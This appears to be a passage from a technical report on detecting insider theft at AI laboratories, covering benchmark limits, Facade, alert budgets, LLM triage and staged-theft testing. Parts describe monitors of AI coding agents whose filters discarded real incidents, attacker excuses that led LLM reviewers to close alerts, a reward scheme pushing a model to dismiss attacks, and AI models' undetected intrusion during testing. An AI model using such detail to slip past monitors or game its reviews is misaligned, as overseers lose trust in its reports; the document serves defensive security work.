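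Language models can read text that the other methods only count, such as commands, questions to an internal assistant and the written reasons in access requests. Bilychenko and colleagues used one only to label the websites that employees visited, and used the isolation forest and local outlier factor to detect unusual behaviour. Other researchers have trained the language model itself on employees' logs. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes a 2025 project that did this in two stages to balance general patterns against each employee's own habits. It also warns that results depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, and that giving the model examples of suspicious logs can make it worse at recognising anything else.

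Having a language model read every record would also be expensive. Senator's team collected about 5.5 million records a day from 5,500 people, which at 50 tokens per record would be 275 million tokens a day. It makes more sense to have a detector that needs little compute pick the few hundred highest-scoring cases and a language model summarise those. An insider can also write some of the text that the model will read, so the model's output alone should not be enough to close a case.

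### Why high scores on invented companies transfer poorly

Researchers test most of these methods on the CERT datasets, which are named after a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University and contain records of invented companies. Release 4.2, a popular version, has about 1,000 employees, of whom about 70 (7%) are insider threats, far more than any real company would expect.

*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013), written by two of the people who built the data, explained its limits early on. It describes a simulation in which invented employees have friends, interests, personalities and a level of job satisfaction. In one scenario, an employee whose colleagues have been laid off becomes unhappy, arrives late and uploads documents to Dropbox. A detector tested on this data may learn that lateness predicts theft, but only because the designers wrote the scenario that way.

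Glasser and Lindauer therefore say that researchers can use the data to confirm that software correctly finds the top 0.1% of employees by use of USB drives, but not to show that those employees are more likely to be thieves. At best, they write, success means that the software detects threats that match the designers' own models of malicious and normal behaviour.

The harmless activity in CERT is also too predictable. In the conference version of their paper, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) argue that tests on it may therefore underestimate false positive rates in large organisations. They add that papers using the data still often report rates of around 1%, which would be unusable at Google. The data also lacks some records a laboratory would rely on, including logs from identity systems and signs that someone is gathering files before a transfer, as *OrgForge-IT* points out.

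Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tested existing detectors on richer data. They had AI agents play the employees of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, each with 20 people. The agents held meetings, wrote emails and produced documents for a month, while some of them carried out attacks. The detectors had an average *F*₁ of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on the new data, and all of them did significantly worse when the test data differed from their training data. A laboratory that buys a detector trained elsewhere should expect a similar loss.

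Even 0.83 probably overstates performance in a real company. About 5 billion of the 25 billion log entries in the new data, or one in five, came from attacks, whereas nearly all activity in a real company is harmless.

Other recent results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Song, Zhang and Gao (2025) rewrote CERT logs as ordinary sentences, trained a language model on them and reported strong results. According to *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), their scores are not directly comparable with those from much other work because they used a different CERT release and unit of measurement. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was better than GPT-4o at finding insiders in synthetic logs on nearly every measure, but Sonnet had also written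 the logs, which may have given it an advantage.

### PRODIGAL: real employees and invented thieves

A better way to test a detector is to hide invented thefts in the records of real people. PRODIGAL, a research system built for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, was tested this way on the records of about 5,500 employees of an organisation that the researchers could not name. Monitoring software on the employees' computers recorded logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing, and the researchers received the data without names. A separate team of experts wrote scenarios of theft and other misconduct based on real cases, and added matching activity to the records of suitable employees. The researchers got the answers only after submitting their results.

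In the first two months, September and October 2012, the main scenario involved three employees who together steal intellectual property to start a rival company. Senator and colleagues reported an AUC of up to 0.979. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The detector with that score needed no examples of theft because it trained on invented anomalies. The software made fake records by choosing each measure independently from the values seen in the real data, so a fake day might combine one person's heavy printing with another's empty inbox. It then trained a classifier to tell real days from fake ones, and treated real days that looked fake as suspicious.

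However, a high AUC does not guarantee a useful list of days to investigate. In September, the same detector had an AUC of 0.970 but put only 2 of the 98 malicious days among the 50 it ranked most suspicious. A detector designed around a ringleader who recruits accomplices had an AUC of 0.806, because it ignored many of the malicious days, but it put 9 of them in its top 50, which made it much better for a team with time to check 50 cases.

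A detector can be useful even if it puts only two malicious days near the top of its ranking. In October there were two groups of thieves, and Goldberg and colleagues report that the best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th, out of about 150,000. An investigator who read the top 17 cases would have had a lead on both groups, even though each group's malicious activity made up only about 0.0003% of that month's records.

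Goldberg and colleagues later extended the trial to 16 months, with 54 examples of 28 scenarios. Twelve detectors ranked first in at least one month, but none did so in more than three, so nobody could have known in advance which to trust. The researchers therefore combined them. Their method first found the cases that the detectors collectively rated most suspicious. It then averaged the scores of detectors that differed from each other but did not weaken that consensus. The combination's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and was usually close to that of the month's best detector.

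The combination also did better than specialised detectors on variations of a known type of attack. In June 2013 the invented thieves took sensitive data using screenshots. On two of the three examples, a detector written for intellectual property theft scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while the combination scored 0.81 and 0.93.

PRODIGAL is among the best public evidence that this kind of detection can work on real activity. However, it could not measure the true false alarm rate, the figure a laboratory most needs, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were doing something wrong. The organisation was also not an AI laboratory, and its staff may have been much more predictable than researchers.

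### Facade: learning who plausibly opens what

Most of the detectors in PRODIGAL relied on the volume of people's activity. Google's Facade instead scores each event, one person opening one resource, by how well the person and the resource fit together. It can therefore flag access to a single document, which a volume-based detector would miss. Google's engineers described Facade in December 2024 and published a revised paper at a security conference in August 2026.

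Facade represents a person mainly by their colleagues, meaning the people they meet, exchange code reviews with, or share a manager or budget with. It represents a document, database table or internal web service by the people who have opened it, weighted by how often they did so, without reading its contents.

The method compares the colleagues of the person opening a document with the people who have opened it before. For a design document that only five chip engineers have opened, the match is close if the next reader is an engineer who reviews their code, and almost nonexistent if the next reader works in advertising sales. Neural networks convert each group into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the two lists. Because the method depends on people rather than file names, it works on documents created after training ended, and a person's score adjusts when they change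 teams.

The software is trained without any known thefts. Suppose Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales forecast. The software labels those real events as normal. It then swaps the files, so that Alice opens the forecast and Bob opens the design, and labels these invented events as suspicious. It invents ten events for every real one. PRODIGAL's best detector uses the same principle.

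Some swaps are harmless, for instance when Alice and Bob do the same job. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that with enough data this does not matter, because the model learns to rank events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action and person together) ÷ [P(action) × P(person)]

Lift is how often a combination occurs among real events, divided by how often random swapping produces it. No classifier can separate real events from swapped ones better than one that uses this ratio. For example, suppose a document accounts for 1 in 10,000 of all openings at the company, but 1 in 100 of those by its project team and 1 in a million of those by finance staff. The lift is 100 for the team and 0.01 for finance. The lower the lift, the more suspicious the event. Neither a rarely opened document nor an employee with an unusual job is suspicious in itself.

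Facade then removes high-scoring events if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a common business reason. This would help with false alarms when a whole team moves to a new project. For web services, the filter cut the false positive rate more than 20-fold at the strict end of the scale, but it made no noticeable difference for documents.

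To test the system, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four goals was to find out about AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The volunteers used their own accounts and took nothing out of the company. Investigators later identified 980 events from these simulated attacks.

The paper's headline false positive rate, as low as 0.0003% for single events, is the rate at which Facade detects the first attack event, not the rate at which it catches most of them. The table assumes about 10 billion events a year, roughly the number left at Google after the software removes duplicates.

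| Share of events audited | Events to audit each year | What the audits would find |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million (0.0003%) | 30,000 | The highest-ranked attack event |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | Four events, all concerning a hardware product |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, and events from three of the four goals |

Google's engineers found that continuously auditing individual events took too many resources, so Facade also ranks people by their past week of activity. Investigators who audited the ten highest-ranked people each day would find three or four of the 15 volunteers. The paper's other headline figure, a rate below 0.01%, comes from dividing those ten people by the total of more than 100,000.

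This is an impressive result for so little work, but it means missing 11 or 12 of the 15. The paper treats this as acceptable because a higher rate of false alarms would make the system unusable, and one confirmed event can lead investigators to the rest. It also assumes that investigators who audit an attacker will always recognise the attack, so real results may be worse.

The test also suited Facade, because the volunteers deliberately went outside their normal work. Facade's main limitation, according to the paper, is that it cannot detect an employee taking sensitive files directly relevant to their own job. Google relies on other defences for that. Facade is therefore strongest against employees snooping in other people's projects, and none of the known theft cases clearly involved that.

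Facade depends on access patterns that differ between teams. If everyone at a laboratory uses the same repository, no one's access to it looks unusual. Facade also ignores resources that more than 2,000 people open in a day. Separating projects would therefore make detection easier as well as limiting access. Facade does not cover automated accounts or AI agents, because they have no meetings or managers. Google has released the core code, but a laboratory with 2,000 staff would have much less data to train it on than Google has.

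Ding copied Google's documents in 2022 and 2023, when Facade had been running for years. The public record doesn't establish that Facade failed. The documents may have been close enough to his work to look normal, or Facade may have ranked him too low for anyone to check. Facade may not have covered the relevant logs at the time, and the paper doesn't describe any scoring of uploads to personal cloud accounts. It may even have raised an alert, since nobody has said publicly what first exposed him. The case does show that a company can have an advanced detector and still lose documents for a year. Google's systems caught Samaneh Ghandali, but nobody has said that Facade was responsible.

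### Slow drift and contaminated baselines

All these detectors assume that most past activity was innocent. If a theft was already under way when the records began, it becomes part of the baseline.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding the simulated attacks to Facade's training data and labelling them as normal. With up to four copies of the attacks in the data, Facade could still find some attack events at the strict rate of 1 in 100,000. With 256 copies or more, its ranking was worse than random. The median and MAD are also little affected by a few days of theft, but if someone steals files on most days, the median will come from a day of theft.

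Slow drift in behaviour is harder to detect because a regularly updated baseline drifts with it. Laboratories can compare current activity with an older, fixed baseline and with the activity of colleagues whose behaviour has not drifted. They can also keep running totals. Ding's small uploads would hardly have affected a daily score, but the total he sent to one outside account would have grown all year.

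Honest people's behaviour also changes over time. A researcher who takes charge of a large training run may move ten times as much data from then on, and her old baseline would keep producing high anomaly scores until someone reset it. A reset should require her manager's approval and a matching change in the project records, because otherwise an insider could get a suspicious history accepted as normal just by asking.

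## Setting thresholds and handling alerts without stopping research

A detector's alert threshold should depend on how many alerts investigators can properly examine, because a theft is still missed if nobody reads the alert.

### From the alert budget to a threshold

Suppose the imaginary laboratory, with its 2,000 staff and 100,000 data movements a day, employs four investigators. Each spends 40 minutes on an alert, so each can close 12 in an eight-hour day.

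4 × 12 = 48 alerts a day

48 ÷ 100,000 = 0.048%

The false positive rate can therefore be at most 0.048%, about a tenth of the 0.5% that produced 500 false alerts a day. Real alerts are too rare to affect this calculation. If the laboratory checks only the 2,000 movements that cross its boundary, the same four people can handle a false positive rate of 2.4%.

To find the threshold, the security team can run the detector on 30 working days of past records without sending alerts. Those records cover 3 million movements, and the budget for the period is 1,440 alerts. The team sorts the movements by score and sets the threshold at the 1,440th highest score, which requires no examples of theft.

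If the team can handle 48 alerts a day, a threshold that produces 48 on an average day is too low, because about half of all days would exceed that budget. If alerts arrived independently, the standard deviation of the daily number would be roughly the square root of the average. An average of 36 would then have a standard deviation of about 6, so 48 would be two standard deviations above the average and the team would fall behind on only about 2% of days. Real alerts come in clusters, so the team needs an average below 36.

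Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The 26 types of attack included abuse of privileged access by insiders and theft of model weights. Canale set the thresholds on three simulated periods, aiming for a budget of ten false positives a day, and then applied them to seven new periods. The better detectors averaged 9 to 11 false positives a day, but each went over ten in two to four of the seven periods.

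A budget also changes which detector looks best. Simple rules that match known bad patterns caught 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1% within a budget of 100 a day. A method that combined weak signals about connected people, devices and jobs caught 71% within a budget of ten a day. The simulation has about 35 attacks a day, far more than any real company faces, so the comparison between detectors is more useful than the percentages.

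Growth in staff and traffic also uses up the budget. When Canale multiplied both by ten and kept the budget at ten, one detector's recall fell from 62% to 32%. A laboratory that hires researchers but no investigators will catch fewer thefts, even if its settings stay the same.

### Grouping alerts by person and week

Software can group each person's alerts from one week into a single case, so nobody investigates the same overnight script 30 times. Suppose the average case contains five alerts and takes 80 minutes, twice as long as a single alert. The four investigators can then close 24 cases a day, which cover 120 alerts instead of 48. The acceptable false positive rate rises from 0.048% to 0.12%, so the laboratory can lower its alert threshold and catch more incidents.

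The software should open the case at the first alert and add later alerts to it. If it waited until the end of the week, an employee like Li, who allegedly copied files a week before his last day, might be gone before anyone read the case.

Grouping works only if the records show which accounts and devices belong to whom. When Canale removed the list of devices and their owners, false positives rose by 64%, because the software treated a person and their laptop as separate suspects. Linking people to their devices and jobs raised recall for attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, within the same budget. The links also spread each attack over more cases, so analysts opened 4.3 cases per detected attack instead of 2.2.

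A week is too short to reveal someone who takes a few files a month, but counting older activity in a person's risk score produces more false positives. In Canale's simulation, lengthening the score's half-life from one hour to 24 hours raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day. It is more practical to keep the daily alert queue short and review running totals for slow thefts separately, perhaps once a month.

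### Removing harmless alerts

Raising the threshold discards real alerts along with harmless ones. Tuning is meant to remove only the harmless ones, usually by giving the software missing information about the work.

The quickest way to reduce false alerts is to exempt an activity from a rule. Canale's software spent 12 hours learning which rules fired on which people and machines during harmless work, then silenced those combinations. False positives fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while recall dropped only from 69% to 60%. The tuned rules caught 85% of attacks of the earlier types, but only 22% of attacks of types that Canale wrote afterwards. Tuning may also exempt a thief who is already active.

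Exemptions should therefore be narrow and temporary. An exemption for a script that copies results to a second cluster might specify the job, the folder, the receiving account, a limit of 5 gigabytes per copy and an end date 90 days away. Alerts would resume if a copy exceeded the limit or if nobody renewed the exemption before it expired.

Researchers can also register large transfers in advance, so that an explanation is on file before any alert. If 200 transfers a day each need a two-minute form, the forms take 400 minutes a day, which is worthwhile only if they prevent at least ten 40-minute investigations a day. The laboratory should therefore ask for a form only when a transfer is likely to raise an alert. Because a thief could also fill in a form, a second person should approve any registration that involves data leaving the boundary, and the software should compare each registration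 with the data actually transferred.

Matching alerts to scheduled jobs or approved tickets requires no extra work from researchers, because the records already exist. But an insider can write a plausible ticket, so the match should rely on facts the insider doesn't control, such as the approver's identity and the scheduler's own record of the job. It should also cover the files and the destination as well as the time.

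Baselines can also account for routine work. Canale found that no detector within the budget caught bulk copying that appeared in only one log. After seeing this gap, Canale added a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day. These baselines caught 29 of the 39 copies with no extra false positives, whereas baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups.

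Asking the employee is often the fastest way to explain an alert. If 30 of the 48 daily alerts need only a five-minute exchange instead of a 40-minute investigation, the team saves 17.5 of its 32 working hours. But asking also warns a thief, as xAI may have warned Li with its demand letter. Investigators should save the logs before they ask, and check the answer with someone else, such as the owner of the route. The law and the need to keep employees' trust limit what they can ask.

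The last adjustment is to set stricter thresholds for the most sensitive files. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 daily movements involve model weights, and the team reserves eight of its 48 alerts for them:

Weights: 8 ÷ 200 = 4%

Everything else: 40 ÷ 99,800 ≈ 0.04%

With a sixth of its alert budget, the laboratory can allow a false positive rate 100 times higher for weights than for other files, which should catch more thefts of weights. However, these false alerts will be concentrated on a few people. If 40 engineers work with weights, each will be the subject of a false alert about once a week. The method also doesn't protect an algorithmic insight in a document that nobody has marked as sensitive.

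### Closer attention when someone resigns

Carnegie Mellon's CERT centre has published the best-known figures on theft by departing staff. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) reported on 48 cases in the centre's database. Well over half of the thieves took at least some information within 30 days of leaving.

Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, then tried to work out how far back an employer should look. The database held 93 cases of intellectual property theft, but only 26 had exact dates and involved a theft that came before the departure and was discovered after it. They fitted a curve to the time between each thief's last theft and departure:

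share of thieves found = 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^(days reviewed)

In a simulation based on this curve, about 70% of last thefts fell in the final 60 days, and slightly over 30% in the final three weeks. The formula gives 46% for 30 days and 93% for 130 days, and reviewing beyond 130 days finds very little more.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly and all the cases came from American courts before 2013. The 46% also seems low compared with the "well over half" reported a year earlier. The security company Cyderes says that CERT's 30-day figure covers 30 days on either side of the departure, which could explain part of the difference.

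There is little newer evidence. BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022) reports a figure from DTEX, which sells insider monitoring and so has a commercial interest in a high number. DTEX drew the figure from hundreds of its own investigations, which are unlikely to represent ordinary departures.

In the two clearest AI cases, a 30-day review would have covered Li's alleged copying, but even a 130-day review would have missed Ding's uploads.

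Reviewing departures still takes little enough time to be worthwhile. If 15% of the imaginary laboratory's staff leave each year and each review takes three hours, 300 reviews take 900 hours, about 11% of the four investigators' time. The laboratory should keep at least 60 days of detailed logs, and preferably far more, because each review has to cover the time before the resignation as well as after it.

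Moore and colleagues (2012) warn that staff who learn about the 30-day window may steal before it opens, and that those who feel watched may become less loyal. They advise treating all leavers by the same criteria. An employer can instead cut off access as soon as someone resigns, but it then loses the weeks in which that person would have handed over their work. The paper's sample rule flags a leaver who emails more than 50,000 bytes a day to outside addresses. This threshold is low enough to catch a short design document, but a researcher could exceed it by sending one chart to a partner. Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation using the whole method in production.

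### Choosing a response

Responses to an alert range from a log entry to a locked account. The choice should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the response would do if the alert were false.

| Response | When it is justified | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The score is below the threshold, or the transfer matches its registration | None for the researcher |
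| Ask | An innocent explanation is likely and the logs are already safe | A few minutes |
| Delay | Data is leaving by an unusual route and can wait | Some hours |
| Block | No legitimate work needs the transfer, such as weights going to a personal account | A failed job or a missed deadline |
| Suspend access | Several independent records point to theft, and a person has reviewed them | Days of lost work and a damaged reputation |

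Investigators don't have to try these in order. If someone appears to be copying weights to a personal account, asking first would give them time to finish. If the evidence is a single odd score, suspension is far too harsh. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American membership organisation, warns in *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) that acting on false positives without enough human checking creates legal and reputational risks. It advises using AI output to support decisions, not to make them.

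Delay is the most useful automatic response because an investigator can reverse it at any time. Blocking a training job is much more expensive. Suppose a run uses 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each, or $20,000 an hour. If an alert stops the run at night, an investigator takes three hours to clear it, and the run loses another hour of work by restarting from its last checkpoint, the interruption costs $80,000.

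4 hours × $20,000 = $80,000

If the theft would cost the laboratory $100 million, blocking pays only when the chance that the alert is real exceeds:

80,000 ÷ (100,000,000 + 80,000) ≈ 1 in 1,250

At 48 false alerts a day, the laboratory gets 12,000 a year. Even if all eight of the thief's alerts exceed the new threshold, only about 1 in 1,500 alerts is real, so blocking every job that raises one would cost more than it saved. The difference is small, and a better detector or a larger loss would make blocking worthwhile. But the laboratory can instead hold the outgoing connection and let the training continue. This prevents the same theft and costs almost nothing, since a training run rarely needs to send data outside.

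Canale also compared automatic responses with human ones. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, while people who reviewed every alert stopped 32, in a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic system needed six human reviews a day instead of 76, but two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. At a real company, where attacks are much rarer, the share of wrong actions would probably be far higher.

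### One alert from trigger to closure

At 9:14 on a Tuesday evening, a job under a researcher's account at the imaginary laboratory starts sending 560 gigabytes to a storage account that nobody at the laboratory has used before. The route normally carries 20 gigabytes of transcripts a week to an outside evaluator. A compact copy of the laboratory's trillion-parameter model would also take up 560 gigabytes.

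Nobody registered the researcher's transfer. The scheduler has a record of the job, but the approved ticket lists a different receiving account. The software pauses the transfer, saves the logs where she cannot change them, and opens a case. It adds to the case a minor alert from Monday, when she opened a project folder for the first time. If the job had read the weights, the software would also have called an investigator at home.

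At nine the next morning, an investigator checks the storage log and finds that the job read only transcripts. Project records show that the researcher joined the evaluation team on Monday, which explains the new folder. Before contacting her, the investigator calls the head of evaluation partnerships, who owns the route. The head explains that the evaluator lost its old files when it moved to a new account, so it asked for 28 weeks of transcripts at once. At 20 gigabytes a week, that comes to 560 gigabytes. The researcher independently gives the same explanation.

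The investigator releases the transfer at 9:40 and closes the case as a benign trigger, noting which records support that conclusion. He replaces the evaluator's old account on the list of approved routes. This correction prevents the same alert from recurring, so he doesn't give the researcher an exemption. The investigation took 40 minutes, but the transfer started more than 12 hours late.

The note about evidence matters because people can close alerts too easily. Anthropic found in 2026 that reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Those flags concerned AI training rather than staff, but an investigator with 47 other alerts to close is also tempted to dismiss one too quickly.

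### Anthropic's review of its coding agents

There are no published figures on staff alerts. The nearest public example of such a review process is Anthropic's monitoring of the AI coding agents its employees use, which covers the agents' actions rather than the employees' own.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes the process as of February 2026. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands, and it raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one transcript for every 500 flags. Without a filter, the imaginary laboratory's four investigators, who can close 240 alerts a week between them, would need about 42 weeks to close one week of those flags.

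In Anthropic's tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 subtle staged attacks and 82 of 83 others. Anthropic had not yet tested the filter, although what happened to almost everything the first model flagged depended on it.

By April, Anthropic had run a small test of a newer version. Staff added five staged transcripts to a day of real traffic, and the filter, which discards 95% of flags, passed four of them to the researchers. But two real incidents, in which a model mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs, never reached the researchers. The first model had flagged both, and Anthropic thinks the filter probably discarded them because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A laboratory that monitors its staff could have the same problem, because a later stage can discard a real case even when the first stage has high recall.

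Researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week by April, and ai.rud.is reports the same figure for August. For human insiders, Anthropic says only that its security team has separate systems that monitor servers and employees' devices.

### Language models as first-line reviewers

A language model could read all 500 alerts that the original threshold produced each day and pass on only the suspicious ones. This works very well in easy tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 100 alerts, half of them real, and it classified 98% correctly. On a second set of 35 alerts, it classified 97% correctly but missed one of the five real ones. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that a group of cooperating models produces substantially fewer false positives than a single model.

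The results are much worse when a model has to find the evidence itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools to search the surrounding logs and 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack, only 225 of which came from the attack itself. It compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning. Even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

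The models often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the model might have searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to check its own answer introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

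Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents gather the evidence, challenge the proposed decision and judge the result. The judging agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. A small open-weight model did nearly as well in the same arrangement, so a laboratory could run it on its own machines instead of sending its logs to another company.

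In the reported results, the system passed on only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, only about six of the imaginary laboratory's 500 daily false alerts would reach a person, so the laboratory could keep its original, more sensitive threshold. It would be unwise to count on this rate, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an outsider scanning a website for weaknesses, which looks nothing like theft by an employee.

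Canale measured how many thefts and other attacks are left with no open alert when a model closes alerts. The models removed about 90% of the false positives but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. In a second design, fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was very confident. With this design, Google's Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 25 attacks that depended on its decisions, but it lost four attacks in three new simulated periods.

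Canale also tested whether attackers could mislead the model with text they had written. Crude instructions to ignore an alert rarely worked, but believable excuses did. An attacker who could keep revising the excuse got a smaller Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks that it had not already dismissed, and the larger model to close 17%. A reviewer, whether human or AI, should therefore check an excuse against records that the suspect cannot edit.

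Training can make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a harmless alert and took away 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned half a point, and sending a harmless alert earned nothing. If the chance that an alert is an attack is *p*, the average rewards are:

Close: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

Send to a person: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert brings a higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. In all six training runs, the model closed more attacks of unfamiliar types than before, and Canale suspects this incentive was why. At the imaginary laboratory, where *p* is about 1 in 1,500, such a model would get the most reward by closing every alert. Managers who judge investigators by the number of alerts they close create a similar incentive.

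For now, a laboratory should use language models to collect evidence, summarise cases and sort the queue. It can let them close low-risk alerts, but a person should decide any case that involves weights or data leaving by an unapproved route.

### Measuring the harm to research

Security teams count thefts and alerts, but researchers bear most of the burden of false alarms, so that burden goes unnoticed unless someone measures it. No AI laboratory appears to have published such figures about its staff monitoring.

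| Measure | What a high number suggests |
|---|---|
| Hours that harmless transfers spent waiting | Investigators are too slow, or the rules delay too much |
| Harmless jobs blocked, and the computing time lost | Automatic blocking is too broad |
| Repeated requests for the same exemption | A rule conflicts with normal work |
| Time taken to answer an export request | Staff will look for unofficial routes |
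| False alerts per person, by team | A few people bear most of the burden |

The team should report the median and longest delays as well as the total. A hundred six-minute waits and a single ten-hour wait both total ten hours, but only the ten-hour wait is likely to make someone miss a deadline. Separating transfer delays from the time people lose also helps. The evaluator's transcripts arrived 12 hours late, but the researcher was asleep for most of that time and spent only a few minutes answering a question.

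Repeated exemption requests are probably the easiest measure to act on. If eight people ask for the same exemption in a month, the laboratory should approve the route for general use and give it an owner, instead of granting eight exemptions that someone will have to review in 90 days.

A laboratory can also set a limit on delays, just as it sets an alert budget. Suppose it accepts 200 hours of delay to harmless transfers a month, and one rule causes 150 of them. The delay may be justified if the rule protects weights, but if it mostly stops people from copying public models, the team should narrow it, even when investigators have time to read every alert it raises.

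## Testing whether the monitoring would catch a theft

A year without a confirmed theft is poor evidence that the monitoring works. Suppose thefts at a laboratory happen at random, once a year on average, and a working monitor catches 80% of them. It catches an average of 0.8 thefts a year, so it catches none in 45% of years (e^(−0.8)). A broken monitor never catches any. If a manager starts the year thinking her monitor is equally likely to be working or broken, a year with no catches should lower her estimate that it works from 50% to 31% (0.45 ÷ 1.45). If thefts happen once a decade instead, her estimate should fall only to 48%.

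The earliest unauthorised intrusion by Anthropic's AI models during testing happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The intruders were AI models rather than staff, but for those three months the company had no more reason to worry than if no intrusion had happened.

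Since real thefts are too rare to measure recall, a laboratory has to stage some.

### Running an authorised exercise

In a staged theft, a volunteer with ordinary access copies a harmless file out of the laboratory while the investigators work as usual. The PRODIGAL researchers instead added invented thefts to existing logs, which tests the detector but not the sensors that write the logs or the people who read the alerts. Those steps matter because each can miss some of the thefts that reach it. If the sensors and detector together flag 95% of thefts, an automatic filter keeps 90% of those, and investigators recognise 90% of what reaches them, the laboratory catches 77% of thefts (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9).

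Only four people should know about a particular exercise: the volunteer, a senior manager who authorises it in writing, a lawyer, and the referee who runs it. Investigators can know that exercises happen during the year, but not when. They telephone the referee before suspending anyone's access or calling the police, and they do this in every serious case so that a call doesn't suggest an exercise is under way.

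A real thief could claim to be part of an exercise. The referee therefore writes down each volunteer's name, file, destination and time in advance, and investigators treat anything not on the list as real.

The volunteers move dummy files. Dummy weights can be a file of random numbers in the usual format and size, stored among real checkpoints. For insights, the dummy can be an invented design document containing code names that a content rule matches. Each file has a unique mark so the referee can confirm where it went and delete every copy. The volunteers send the files to an outside account that the laboratory owns but has left off its list of approved accounts. Nobody should stage a theft with real weights, because a mistake would leak them.

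The cases should cover the signs seen in known thefts, including those that monitoring is bad at spotting. A set of 20 might look like this:

| Staged theft | Number | Sign it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| A dummy checkpoint copied to an outside account | 4 | Copying to outside storage, in bulk |
| Two or three documents a week to an outside account, for three months | 6 | Copying to outside storage, slowly, as Ding did |
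| Several hundred documents copied by a volunteer whom the personnel records list as leaving | 4 | A new job |
| Another project's design documents opened but not copied | 3 | Access outside one's project |
| Questions to the internal AI assistant about other people's projects | 3 | Searches unrelated to one's role |

The table omits photographing screens because file monitoring cannot detect it. The laboratory can count that method as a miss without running a test.

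If each case takes investigators 80 minutes, all 20 take about 27 hours of work, which is less than one working day for the imaginary laboratory's team of four. Spreading the cases over six months, with some at night and at weekends, makes them harder to recognise as a test.

For each case, the referee records when the copying began, when an alert fired, when a person recognised the case as a possible theft and when somebody stopped it. Only the person's recognition should count as detection, because software can record copying long before anyone reads the record, as xAI's software did with Li's alleged copying.

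Measuring detection time and response time separately shows which one needs work. When contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026, one unreleased model was reachable for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A laboratory with those figures should spend its money on detection, because its response is already fast.

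Average detection time can make a slow team look faster than it is, because it leaves out the thefts the team never detected. Suppose investigators detect three of five staged thefts, after 1, 3 and 20 hours. The average is 8 hours, but the median of all five, with the two misses counted as longer than any other time, is 20 hours. Setting a detection deadline for each case beforehand also helps. For a copy of the weights, the deadline is the shortest time in which the egress limit allows the copy to finish. A document can be taken in seconds, so detection can only limit what happens afterwards.

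### What 20 staged thefts can prove

If investigators catch 18 of 20 staged thefts, the best estimate of recall is 90%, but because the test is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

The lower end is the recall at which a team would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more:

190 × 0.683¹⁸ × 0.317² + 20 × 0.683¹⁹ × 0.317 + 0.683²⁰ ≈ 0.025

(There are 190 ways to choose which two of the 20 thefts the team misses.) The upper end is the recall at which a team would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer.

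The same method shows how little some published tests prove:

| Test | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filter for alerts about AI agents | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| Google's Facade, with ten people audited a day | 4 of 15 | 8% to 55% |
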